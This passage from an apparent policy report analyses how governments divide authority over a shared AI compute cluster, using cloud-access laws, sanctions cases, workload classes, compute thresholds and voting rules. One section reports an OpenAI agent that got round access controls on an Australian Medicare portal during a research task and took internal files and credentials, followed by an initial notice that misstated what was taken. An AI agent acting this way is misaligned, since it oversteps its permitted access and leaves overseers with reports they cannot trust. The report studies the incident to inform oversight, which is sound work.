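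Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, similarly protects non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the Union, which could include industrial records or the weights of an AI model. Providers must take technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining the data where this would conflict with European or national law. If no international agreement covers a request, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be reasoned, proportionate and specific, and allows a court to review the provider's objection and consider the interests that EU law protects. Even then, the provider may hand over only the minimum amount of data, and must generally tell the customer first unless law enforcement requires secrecy.

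At a French Senate inquiry into public procurement on 10 June 2025, a senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened. He explained that Microsoft examines each request and resists those it considers unfounded, but must comply with valid ones. His answer is strong evidence about the law, since a company has every commercial reason to give such a guarantee if it can, but it reveals little about how often these requests succeed.

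Other American companies are in much the same position. Anthony (2026), in *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act*, reports on a buyer's guide that graded seven large cloud companies on how much control they leave to customers. According to the guide, none of them had a way to deal with the act.

### An operator between two states

Suppose S orders the operator to copy the half-trained model that the tenant from A keeps on the example cluster, and H has a law like Article 32 that forbids the transfer. The operator can first contest the order in S. If S were the United States, the CLOUD Act would give the operator 14 days to ask a court to cancel or narrow the order, provided the customer was a foreigner living abroad and disclosure risked breaking the law of a country with a US data-sharing agreement, such as Britain or Australia. If H had no such agreement, the operator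 could still invoke comity, a doctrine under which judges weigh the interests of both states. It could also ask S's investigators to go through H's authorities, which would remove the conflict but take longer.

An operator can also arrange in advance to be unable to comply. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft service that lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and withdraw access at any time, so that the company holds data it cannot read. In another arrangement, a local company operates the cloud using the American company's technology. Who staffs the cloud then matters as much as who owns it. Amit Eyal Govrin, lead author on the guide that Anthony describes, points out that if an AWS region in Frankfurt goes down, the alert may go to an engineer in Seattle or Hyderabad. AWS also runs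 a separate region in Brandenburg that EU citizens are responsible for.

If these measures fail, the operator must decide which law to break. Its choice will depend on the size of the penalties and on where its people and money are. A company with its headquarters and most of its revenue in S has a great deal to lose by defying S, but H can counter that pressure if it is willing to arrest the company's local staff.

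Conflicting orders about computation are harder to reconcile than conflicting orders about data. An operator can give copies of a file to two governments, but it cannot both stop a training run and continue it. Suppose the operator has engineers in state S and the machines are in state H. If S orders the run stopped and H orders it continued, the engineers in S can close the tenant's account within minutes, and H cannot easily restart the job without the passwords. If the orders are reversed, H can cut the power. In both cases the state that wants to stop the work has the advantage, at least for the first few days.

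None of the disclosure laws above resolves such a conflict. The CLOUD Act covers preserving and handing over data, and Article 48 and Article 32 restrict transfers and access. Orders to stop a service usually come from sanctions, export controls or emergency powers. The EU's one instrument against such orders is the Blocking Statute of 1996, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, chiefly those on Cuba and Iran.

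The EU's Court of Justice considered that statute in a dispute between Bank Melli Iran and Telekom Deutschland. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its telephone and internet contracts with the bank's Hamburg branch, which was under US sanctions. Telekom Deutschland's parent company, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half of its turnover in the United States. In December 2021 the court held that the ban on complying with the sanctions applies even when no American authority has specifically ordered the company to comply, and that the company may have to prove that it had another reason for ending the contract. It also held that national courts must consider whether cancelling the termination would cause the company disproportionate financial loss. The statute's protection is limited, since it covers only the sanctions that the EU has listed and gives way if the company would lose too much American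 business.

Even fewer laws let a government order a company to run something. The US Defense Production Act allows the president to require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work, and it could plausibly apply to computing capacity. The government could then direct how the machines are used as well as stop them, but it would have to rely on the operator to carry out the order.

To reassure customers, Microsoft and AWS have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to compensate customers whose data they disclose in breach of the GDPR. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that the companies' "sovereignty controls" do not remove exposure to American jurisdiction. The promise to go to court does not commit the companies to keep services running while the court decides. A customer that holds its own encryption keys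 can keep its data secret from a provider and still lose the service.

### The European proposal

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a draft regulation of 3 June, addresses the risks that foreign laws could require access to data and that decisions abroad could interrupt service. According to its explanatory memorandum, three non-European companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. The EU's existing Data Act helps somewhat with interruptions by making it easier for customers to change providers, but the Commission argues that it does not create European alternatives.

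The draft would establish four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services and require member states to assess which public activities need which level. The framework would apply to most cloud providers that serve the public sector, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026). Digital Magazin summarises the levels, relying on reporting by the German news site netzpolitik.org. The first requires providers to keep the data in European data centres. The second rules out a remote shutdown by a non-EU state. The third requires the provider to have its headquarters and control in the EU and to employ staff with European citizenship, and the fourth adds requirements for hardware.

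These steps follow roughly the same order as Hawkins and colleagues' three levels (territory, provider and equipment), with protection against a shutdown added after the first. The Commission expects about 70% of government data to need only level 1, 20% level 2 and 9% level 3, so most government data would sit on services for which the draft does not require protection against being switched off from abroad. That may be reasonable for data such as a library catalogue. The main difficulties are deciding which data belongs at level 2 and proving that a company with a foreign parent could really refuse an order to shut down.

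The law firm CMS argues in *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* that ownership, establishment and jurisdiction are relevant but blunt tests of the risk. The objection has some force, because a European company with many American customers and American chips can come under heavy pressure from Washington, as Telekom Deutschland did. But a foreign order can reach a company most directly through a foreign parent, and a test that ignored ownership would miss the risk Carniaux described to the French senators. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), several European stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

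Parliament and the Council of member states must still agree on a text before the draft can become law. Parliament's two lead negotiators, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented their amendments on 11 November 2026. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports that they want common standards and accredited auditors, so that a provider cannot choose the country where a label is easiest to get. Van Lanschot said of the risk of interruption that "someone else can switch it off."

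They would also extend the assessments to private companies in critical sectors such as energy. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, an analysis by a British technology trade association, quotes the proposed wording. The higher levels would apply only to a company's critical activities. Where critical and ordinary work share infrastructure, the company could comply by separating them through technical, organisational or contractual means. On a shared cluster, one tenant's work could then have stricter protection than another's without a separate building.

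### The suspension of Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company, has already experienced the kind of interruption that the European draft is meant to prevent, in its case after European sanctions. Nayara runs a large refinery at Vadinar in Gujarat, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns just over 49% of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara as part of a package of measures against Russia. Four days later, Microsoft suspended Nayara's access to services that included its email and Teams, Microsoft's meeting and messaging software.

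Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, saying that it had paid for its licences, that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data without notice, and that neither American nor Indian law required this. India's government had already said that it does not recognise unilateral sanctions. By 30 July Microsoft had restored the services, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the suspension had been lawful.

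Ownership explains very little about why Nayara lost service. Its rights in its data and its paid licences did not keep the service running. Rosneft's shareholding helps explain why the EU targeted Nayara, but it gave the EU no way to switch anything off.

Jurisdiction explains more. EU sanctions apply on EU territory, to EU citizens and companies wherever they are, and to business that anyone does at least partly in the EU. It is not obvious that they covered an American group's services to an Indian refinery. But the EU had jurisdiction over Microsoft's European subsidiaries and employees, and a cautious lawyer might have advised the whole group to stop. The United States, Microsoft's home state, had not ordered it to do so. India had a clear territorial claim over Nayara and Microsoft's Indian business, and a court in which to assert it. The timing suggests that the lawsuit contributed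 to the reversal, but Microsoft may also have reconsidered its reading of the sanctions.

Microsoft, not any of the three governments, exercised effective control when it suspended the accounts. It could close them remotely, and it did so on its own interpretation of a law whose application was doubtful. The EU got the result for about a week without having to prove that its law applied. India had the customer, the refinery and the court within its territory, but its government could not restore the accounts itself. It would be an overstatement to call this European control over an Indian company's computing, because the suspension lasted only as long as Microsoft kept to its interpretation of its duties.

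No government asked for Nayara's emails in this dispute, so disclosure law could not help either side. Nayara needed a right to uninterrupted service, or another supplier. It reportedly turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, for its email. The tenant from A would find it much harder to replace 24,000 accelerators in the middle of a training run. In eight days without them, it would lose 4.6 million chip-hours, worth between $22 million and $46 million at the two rental prices used earlier for the Saudi site.

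## Defining classes of use and classes of target

When S orders the operator to stop a tenant's training run, S and H both know which job is in dispute, but most jobs on a large cluster start and finish without any government hearing of them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI searched its past work for incidents involving agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and can use websites and other software. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". No ministry could approve that many jobs one at a time.

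Authority over use therefore has to attach to a class of jobs. Whoever holds it can permit, forbid or set conditions on every job in the class, including jobs nobody has thought of yet. This also suits tenants, who want to know whether a government will allow their work before they pay for 24,000 accelerators, and who don't want an official reading each job to approve it. A government could still decide on the very largest jobs individually. The example cluster could finish only about six training runs a year of the size worked out below, so S could license each one. But S would first need a rule about which jobs require a licence, and that rule defines a class.

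### Classes of use

A use class is a category of workloads that share an activity, a scale, a purpose or a kind of user.

Classes of use based on activity separate training from inference, and both from other computing such as weather forecasting. Scale is the amount of computing a job uses. Purpose is what the tenant wants the result for. The draft conditions for Intourist's computers allowed only civil purposes, and the end-use rules in export law also define classes by purpose. A user class depends on who runs the job or receives its results, as in the US government's June 2026 order that Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from its most capable models. Rules often combine these features. For example, a ban on large training runs by unlicensed companies combines activity, scale and user.

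All four features describe the tenant's side of the job, so they don't identify the network it enters or the people it is used to watch, who may live in a country with no other connection to the cluster.

### Classes of target

A target class is a category of things or people that a workload acts on. A workload acts on a thing or a person if it does at least one of the following:

- It changes or disrupts the thing.
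- It obtains information from the thing that the holder has not made public.
- It collects or analyses information about people in order to identify, follow or influence them.

Many jobs have no target in this sense. A weather forecast has none, and neither does a model in training on a library of licensed books. A target can also belong to the tenant, as when a bank tests its own defences. Jobs in the same use class can have very different targets:

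| Use class | One target | Another target |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a network for weaknesses | The tenant's own network | A foreign ministry's network |
| Turning recorded speech into text | Calls to a company's own helpline | Intercepted calls of a civilian population |
| Collecting statistics online | Tables that an agency has published | Internal files on the same agency's server |
| Analysing satellite images | Wheat fields | An army's positions |

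Suppose the tenant from B tests its own network on Monday and a foreign ministry's on Tuesday. It uses the same program, number of accelerators and staff, and on both days it says it is doing security research. A rule based only on the use class "security testing" has to allow both jobs, which permits an attack on a foreign government, or forbid both, which stops the tenant from looking for holes in its own defences. A rule that also specifies the target can allow Monday's job and forbid Tuesday's.

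### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In August 2025 The Guardian reported claims that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls recorded in mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August, and in September it disabled some services to a unit within Israel's defence ministry. Brad Smith, the company's president, explained the decision to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*.

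Microsoft's standard terms of service forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. This class combines a purpose (surveillance), a scale (mass) and a target (civilians). Storage and AI services have many harmless uses, so a ban on those activities would have affected every customer. A ban by user would have covered all of Israel's Ministry of Defense, whereas Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would continue its work to protect the cybersecurity of Israel and other countries in the region.

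Microsoft had trouble establishing whether the work fell into the forbidden class because it had promised not to open customers' content in such investigations. It searched its own business records instead, including financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that the ministry used AI services. Smith wrote that the evidence supported "elements of" The Guardian's reporting. He also thanked the newspaper, because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. Microsoft depended on outsiders to learn whose calls it was storing.

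The operator was American, the tenant Israeli and the data centre Dutch, while the people under surveillance lived in Gaza and the West Bank. Smith presented the decision as Microsoft's own, under its contract, so it bound nobody else. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces The Guardian's report that Israel's Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to its request for comment. If the sources were right, Microsoft's rule moved the work without ending it, and defining a class of target protects people only as far as other operators apply the same definition.

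### What makes a class workable

A class is of practical use if it meets four conditions:

- Someone can observe whether a job belongs to it, early enough to act.
- No job belongs to two classes, or a priority rule determines which class counts.
- Every job belongs to some class.
- A tenant cannot change a job's class by renaming the job or splitting it into parts.

None of the five ways of drawing classes meets all of these conditions unaided.

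| Class by | Who can observe it | Overlaps | Jobs left over | Renaming and splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Usually the operator | Some jobs generate text and train on it | Needs a class for other computing | A new name has no effect, but a tenant may disguise the job's pattern |
| Scale | The operator, from its billing records | None | None | Splitting defeats it unless someone adds up the parts |
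| Purpose | Mainly the tenant | Common, as research can be both civil and military | Jobs with no stated purpose | A new name is often enough |
| User | The operator, if it checks identities | One person can belong to several groups | None, if there is a class for unknown users | Front companies and resale defeat it |
| Target | The tenant, the target or neither | One job can have many targets | Needs a class for jobs without a target | A new name has no effect, but a tenant can run the harmless steps separately |

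Activity and scale do best on observation. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that cloud companies already collect most of the information needed to tell what type of workload a customer is running and how much computing it has consumed. The companies have billing records and basic technical data on how their hardware is working, so they probably don't need to read the customer's code. They cannot establish finer details in this way, such as what kind of data a model is learning from or whether its developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues also regard deliberate disguise as an unsolved problem. (How an operator classifies workloads technically is a matter of enforcement.)

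Purpose is the weakest basis for defining classes of use, because a tenant can misstate it. The IBM employee who checked the logs of China's weather computers knew this. Declaring a purpose still has some value, since a tenant that lies has broken its contract and can lose its account, but this helps mostly after someone has discovered the lie.

User classes work well for a few large customers who sign long contracts. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that they work less well for inference, because the operator receives enormous numbers of small requests, often from other software. Resale makes users even harder to classify. When Together AI rents IBM's machines to serve its own customers, IBM can identify Together AI more easily than the people whose questions the machines process.

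An advantage of a target class over the others is that it applies however a tenant describes its job. A tenant may call its job "security research", but if it entered a foreign ministry's network, the ministry can prove that once it notices, though usually only after the harm is done.

### A threshold of 10²⁶ operations

Scale is the only feature in the table that puts every job in exactly one class, which helps explain its appeal to lawmakers. They usually measure scale by the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

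Suppose each of the 48,000 accelerators in the example cluster can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that 40% of this capacity does useful work. The cluster then performs

48,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 = 1.92 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

Dividing 10²⁶ by this rate gives about 5.2 million seconds, or 60 days. The run would take 80 days if we assumed 30% useful work, and 48 days if we assumed 50%. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the length of the run could therefore misjudge its size considerably.

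The tenant from A wants only half of the cluster for two months, so it would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations there. If S requires a licence only above 10²⁶, the tenant doesn't need one. Now suppose it rents another 24,000 accelerators in a different country and trains the same model on both sites at once. The whole run reaches 10²⁶, but each operator sees a job half that size. The distance between the sites wastes some capacity, but the tenant may accept that loss. It could also stop the run at a single site just below the threshold and resume it under another company's name.

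The rule therefore has to add up the parts and define what counts as a part. Adding up everything that one tenant trains, including through its subsidiaries, is fairly easy if the operators share their records, but this would also catch a university that trained two unrelated models of 6 × 10²⁵ operations each. Adding up everything that goes into one model fits the rule's purpose better, but only the developer may know whether the work at two sites belongs to the same model. A reasonable compromise is to add up by tenant first and then let the tenant prove that its runs are separate. The operators would still need to report to a common body, or to governments that exchange reports, because neither operator can calculate the total alone.

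The European Union's AI Act puts the duty on the developer instead. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total, and it places extra obligations on the developer of such a model. The tenant from A would pass this threshold after 12 days on half of the example cluster. Renting a second site would not avoid it, because the total includes a model's training at every site. Ansari compares this law with two other regimes. American Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models above 10²⁶ operations, but the government has revoked it. The British code of practice uses comparable benchmarks less prescriptively and has no statutory force. All three apply their thresholds to training and do not address inference.

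This silence is the basis of Ansari's main criticism. A model can often solve harder problems if it makes many attempts or reasons for longer before answering, which takes more computing at inference but no extra training. He suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations of training in one design might need only 10²⁴ in another that uses more computing at inference. The example cluster could perform 10²⁴ operations in under 15 hours. His training figures are illustrative, not measured, but it is plausible that computing at inference can replace some training. Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model or reusing parts of one, techniques he takes from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos.

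A training-compute threshold is a poor measure of danger, and Ansari cites Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable. It is much better for choosing which few jobs deserve a closer look, because an operator can apply it without reading anything confidential. Ansari accepts thresholds as a pre-screen. But a state that wants authority over dangerous uses would need other classes as well.

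### Putting the classes in order

A simple scheme for the example cluster could combine several kinds of class and check each job against the classes in a fixed order. The job would belong to the first class it matches.

| Question | Class |
|---|---|
| Does the job act on a system without its holder's permission, or carry out mass surveillance of civilians? | Restricted target |
| Does it train a model whose training has passed, or will pass, 10²⁶ operations across all sites? | Large training |
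| Does it train any other model? | Ordinary training |
| None of these | General use |

A use that fits more than one class belongs to the first one listed, so a large training run that attacks a foreign network is in the restricted class. The last row covers weather forecasts, chat services and any use that nobody foresaw. Because the large class counts computing "across all sites", a tenant cannot avoid it by splitting a training run between sites. The tenant from A would be in the ordinary class while it used only its half of the cluster, but would move to the large class once it rented the second site to train the same model.

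Governments would disagree about the top row. An intelligence service regards some foreign ministries as legitimate targets and does not ask permission, so its government might refuse any definition that covered the service's work. The definition could still be clear, and governments could then argue about who may grant exceptions.

### Science with two uses

Some research helps both vaccine developers and weapons programmes. The two may run the same calculation on the same data, in which case nothing at the machine distinguishes them. India's weather computer was an easier case because the aircraft engineers openly asked to use it.

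Target classes don't help here because the calculation has no target while it runs. It gets one only if somebody later uses the result as a weapon, possibly in another country and without a computer. The scheme above would class the calculation as ordinary training or general use.

A government could define a class by subject, such as all large models trained on biological data, and admit only users it had checked. The operator would then have to establish what data a customer uses, rather than what the customer intends. This is an improvement, but at present the operator cannot do it without direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even while a machine processes it, might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. Until then, the operator would have to rely on the customer's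 declaration and on identity checks. The restriction would also slow down much harmless medical research, so the government would have to decide how much delay to accept.

### Inference that produces training data

Developers often use one model to write training examples for another. While the first model is writing them, the job looks the same as answering customers.

Suppose a tenant spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on writing examples and the same amount on training a new model with them. Each stage takes 36 days on the whole cluster. The scheme classes the first stage as general use and the second as ordinary training, although producing the new model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total. A rule that ignores the first stage lets a developer stay below the threshold by moving work into it. But if the rule counts all inference whose output is later used in training, a company that trains on years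 of its old answers to customers would be treated as having done an enormous training run.

A narrower rule could count inference only when the tenant produced the output in order to train on it. This rule would again depend on the tenant's purpose and have all the same weaknesses, but it would leave some evidence. The tenant would have to declare the amount of this inference when it applied to train the new model, and the operator could compare the declaration with what it had billed the tenant.

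In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and its developer adjusts it according to the results, so a single job alternates between generating answers and training. Because the first question in classifying a job is whether it trains a model, the whole job counts as training, including the part spent generating answers.

### A research task that reached a government portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened files that were not public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

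The task was an innocuous research question of the sort users might ask, one of those OpenAI was using to train and evaluate an experimental internal model. *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026) reports that the question concerned government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026) that it meant its models to answer from published statistics. When the model struggled to find the figures, it took unauthorised steps and obtained internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, and Australian officials said that the portal is separate from the systems that handle individual claims.

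The job's use class was the same before and after the intrusion. The activity was training and evaluation, the user was OpenAI, and the assigned purpose was a question about skin medicines. Only the target changed, from published tables to a government's internal files. A rule that classified the job only at the start would have treated it as ordinary training throughout. A workable scheme therefore has to reclassify a job when its target changes.

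That requires a clear boundary between what is public and what is not. OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian agencies. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents failed to get round the access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. At the Victorian health department, OpenAI said it was unclear how accessible the information should have been, because that depended on the agency's policies. An operator on another continent may not know those policies, but it could treat any attempt to get round an access control, successful or not, as crossing the boundary.

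Nobody noticed the change of target in time. Australia's systems did not detect the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would examine why. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and notified the agency 29 days later, on 10 September, by writing to a public inbox for security tips. Information Age reported that OpenAI said in this email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials. The company's later account lists credentials among what the model retrieved, so even the party with the best records did not at first describe the incident correctly. In a statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

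The developer was American and the target was Australian, regardless of where the machines were. Australia could claim jurisdiction because of the effects on its territory, but it could not see the work or stop it. A rule that applied only to tenants would also not have covered the incident, because OpenAI was using its own model for its own training. Heim and colleagues had warned in 2024 that an AI company should not be able to avoid oversight by classifying its computing as internal.

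OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring. Network restrictions can enforce a target class without anyone having to judge a job's purpose. The operator specifies which systems an agent may reach, and the agent is blocked from all others, whatever its reasons for trying to reach them. However, a short list of approved sites would defeat the purpose of training a model to find information across the internet.

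On 10 November 2026 Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence that would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Such an offence would depend on what the model did, so a company could not escape it by showing that the task it assigned was harmless. A court's main difficulty would be deciding which steps were reasonable.

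It is less clear what Australian law already forbids. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason, Albanese did not answer directly. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027, which would make reporting such incidents mandatory. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a reporting duty and acknowledged that notification was still voluntary.

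## Rules for dividing authority over a class of use

Every job on the example cluster now belongs to one of four use classes, but five governments could claim the right to approve or refuse the jobs in any of them. They need a rule for turning five opinions into one decision. There are six main candidates:

- One lead authority: a single government decides for the whole class, and the others can only advise it.
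- Reserved vetoes: a lead decides, but other parties may refuse on grounds that everyone agreed in advance.
- Joint consent: every party has to agree.
- A quorum: a set number of parties has to agree, such as three of five. (In most committees a quorum is the number who must attend. Here it is the number who must approve.)
- Weighted votes: each party's vote counts in proportion to its money, machines or other contribution.
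- An independent allocator: a body that belongs to none of the parties decides, using criteria they have agreed.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Who can block a job | In an emergency | If a party is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lead authority | The lead, and tenants in a hurry | The lead | The lead acts at once | Only the lead's silence matters |
| Reserved vetoes | Each veto holder, on its listed grounds | The lead, or a veto holder on those grounds | The lead acts, and a veto may come too late | The veto lapses after a deadline |
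| Joint consent | Every party | Any party | Nothing new starts until all have answered | The job waits, unless silence counts as consent |
| Quorum of three in five | Any three parties that agree | Any three that withhold approval | Three reachable parties are enough | Silence works like a refusal |
| Weighted votes | The largest contributors | Anyone with enough weight | Quick if one party has a majority | A small party's silence changes little |
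| Independent allocator | Tenants and weaker parties, if it is truly independent | The allocator | It decides at once but needs others to act | Nothing changes |

The way a joint-consent rule treats silence can matter as much as the number of approvals it requires. If all five parties must approve explicitly, a request fails when one ministry doesn't reply, even if it only lost the letter. If silence counts as consent after a deadline, a state with two officials handling requests will approve most of those they haven't had time to read, and a tenant could exploit this by filing many requests at once.

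The best emergency rule depends on what the parties can undo. A tenant can resume a paused training run from a saved copy, but nobody can recall a finished model once it has been copied out of the facility. Any one government could therefore reasonably be allowed to pause a large run for, say, 72 hours, with a quorum required for anything longer. For the tenant from A, with 24,000 accelerators, such a pause would waste 1.7 million chip-hours, worth $8 million to $17 million at the two rental prices used earlier. If a government had to cover that cost whenever the others disagreed with it, it would be more careful about ordering a pause. The same rule would be bad for a chat service that hospitals rely on, because the interruption itself would cause harm.

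Weighted voting appeals to whoever pays most, so designers often balance it with other rules. The usual example is Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes its members as shareholders whose votes depended on how much they invested and how much they used the system. Intelsat also had a chamber with one vote per country, and some decisions required supermajorities.

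An independent allocator shifts the dispute from votes to the allocator's appointment, budget and dismissal. It also can't enforce its decisions or control access to the machines itself, so it depends on the operator to follow its decisions. The closest working examples are in public science, such as the EuroHPC supercomputers and the computing grid of the Large Hadron Collider.

### NATO's mixture of rules

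NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, combines joint consent with delegated control and reserved vetoes. According to NATO, its members do not vote at any committee level and instead consult until they reach a decision all can accept. *NATO decision-making* (2024), a paper from FOI, the Swedish defence research agency, notes that the founding treaty does not mention this procedure.

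In practice, a proposal passes under the "silence procedure" unless a member objects before a deadline. *To Protect the Pledge*, an article in a Columbia University journal, argues that this makes agreement more likely, because a government with reservations can go along with a proposal without casting an official vote. Greece did this over Kosovo. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), every member knew how uncomfortable Greece was with going to war against Serbia, but Greece knew what its allies wanted and chose not to object.

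States that agree to a NATO operation keep full command of their forces, which covers every aspect of their operations and administration, and transfer only operational or tactical control to the NATO commander. Operational control lets the commander direct units for particular missions, usually within limits of function, time or place. Tactical control covers only the local movements that a task requires. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) lists this transfer of authority among the activities that come before an operation begins.

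States can also attach national caveats. Sõnaveeb, an Estonian dictionary portal, gives NATO's definition of a caveat as any national restriction that keeps NATO commanders from using a force fully in line with the approved plan. The government imposes this veto in advance, and the commander cannot contest it during the operation.

*NATO at War* (2014) describes an example from Meymana, a city in north-western Afghanistan, in the spring of 2006. Rioters attacked a Norwegian reconstruction team, which called for help from nearby NATO forces. The mission's command could not send them because their governments' caveats forbade it. Saideman and Auerswald, in *Comparing Caveats*, conclude that such restrictions made the alliance less effective in Afghanistan and caused resentment among its members. But without the power to set such limits, governments might have sent fewer troops or none. The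 political scientist David Lake, endorsing a book on the same war by Auerswald and Saideman, wrote that each country's forces "remain subordinate to national political leaders" despite NATO's centralised structure.

A computing agreement could copy this structure. The owner would keep its property, and the states would keep their jurisdiction. The operator would control a class of use for a fixed period, and each state would list the jobs it will never support. H, for instance, might exclude any job that acts on its own government's networks.

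However, the comparison fails in an important way because NATO members contribute separate battalions, while the parties to the example cluster contribute different parts of the same machine. H supplies the site and the electricity, O's company supplies the chips, and S supplies the export licence and the administrators. A NATO caveat restricts only the battalion of the state that imposed it. If any party to the cluster withholds its part from a job, the job cannot run, so every caveat acts as a veto on the whole job.

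The parties could get closer to NATO's position by dividing the chips. Suppose each of the five owned 9,600 accelerators and set its own caveats for them. A request for 24,000 would then need three willing owners, since two would have only 19,200. This gives the same result as a quorum of three in five, without a vote. The refusing owners' machines would be free for other work, though H could still switch off all of them.

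A battalion also has officers who answer to their own capital and can refuse an order that breaks a caveat. An accelerator runs whatever the administrator schedules, so O would have to trust an operator from S to respect O's restrictions and report honestly. A state that is unhappy with a NATO mission can bring its troops home, but O's company can't take 48,000 accelerators out of H if H closes the border to them.

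### An authority table for the example cluster

No single rule suits all four classes. The table below gives each government a role in each class. O's government does not own the chips, so we assume that the company that owns them agreed to the seat in its contract.

| Use class | H | O | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted target | Must consent | Must consent | Must consent | Must consent | Must consent |
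| Large training | One vote | One vote | One vote | One vote | One vote |
| Ordinary training | Veto on listed grounds | Receives reports | Leads | Veto over its own tenant | Veto over its own tenant |
| General use | May order a short pause | Receives reports | Sets standing rules | May add rules for its own tenant | May add rules for its own tenant |

The top row covers exceptions to a ban, such as an operation against another state's network, and requires all five to agree. The state that owns the network is not one of the five, so unanimity protects it only by making an exception unlikely, and would not protect it at all if all five were its enemies. In the bottom row, nobody approves individual jobs.

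The parties are most likely to argue about the rule for large training. Suppose the tenant from A asks to do the 10²⁶-operation run discussed earlier, split between the example cluster and a second site abroad. A approves because the developer is its own company. O approves because the owner wants the rent, and S approves after reading the developer's safety plan. H refuses because it fears the model will help A's armed forces. B does not answer before the deadline.

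If any one party can block a use by refusing, H's refusal is enough to block it. The tenant can then go to another provider or offer H something in return for its consent, perhaps a share of the finished model's revenue.

If the lead authority decides, the result depends on who leads. S would approve the run and H would forbid it. The parties would in effect have settled this request years earlier, when they chose the lead, without knowing what the request would be.

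Under a three-of-five rule, the votes of A, O and S are just enough. If S had also stayed silent, there would be two approvals, one refusal and two missing answers. The request would then pass if silence counted as consent and fail if it counted as nothing. It would also fail if A had to abstain on its own company's request and three approvals were still required. An agreement that specifies "three of five" without rules on silence and conflicts of interest leaves the hardest cases undecided.

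The host could still cut the power after losing the vote. A quorum therefore binds the host only if it has more to gain from the whole agreement than from stopping this one run.

### What each rule lets through

A rule that blocks more harmful requests usually blocks more harmless ones too. To see how much, suppose the five governments decide independently, and each approves a harmless request with probability 0.9 and a harmful one with probability 0.3. These figures are invented, but they describe governments that can usually tell harmful requests from harmless ones and sometimes get it wrong.

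If each government independently approves with probability *p*, all five approve with probability *p*⁵. For a harmless request this is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For a harmful one it is 0.3⁵, or 0.2%.

At least three approve with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

The three terms are the probabilities of exactly three, exactly four and all five approvals, and the coefficients 10 and 5 count the ways of choosing who approves. For a harmful request, the sum is 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002, or 16%. For a harmless request, it is 99%.

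| Rule | Harmless requests approved | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
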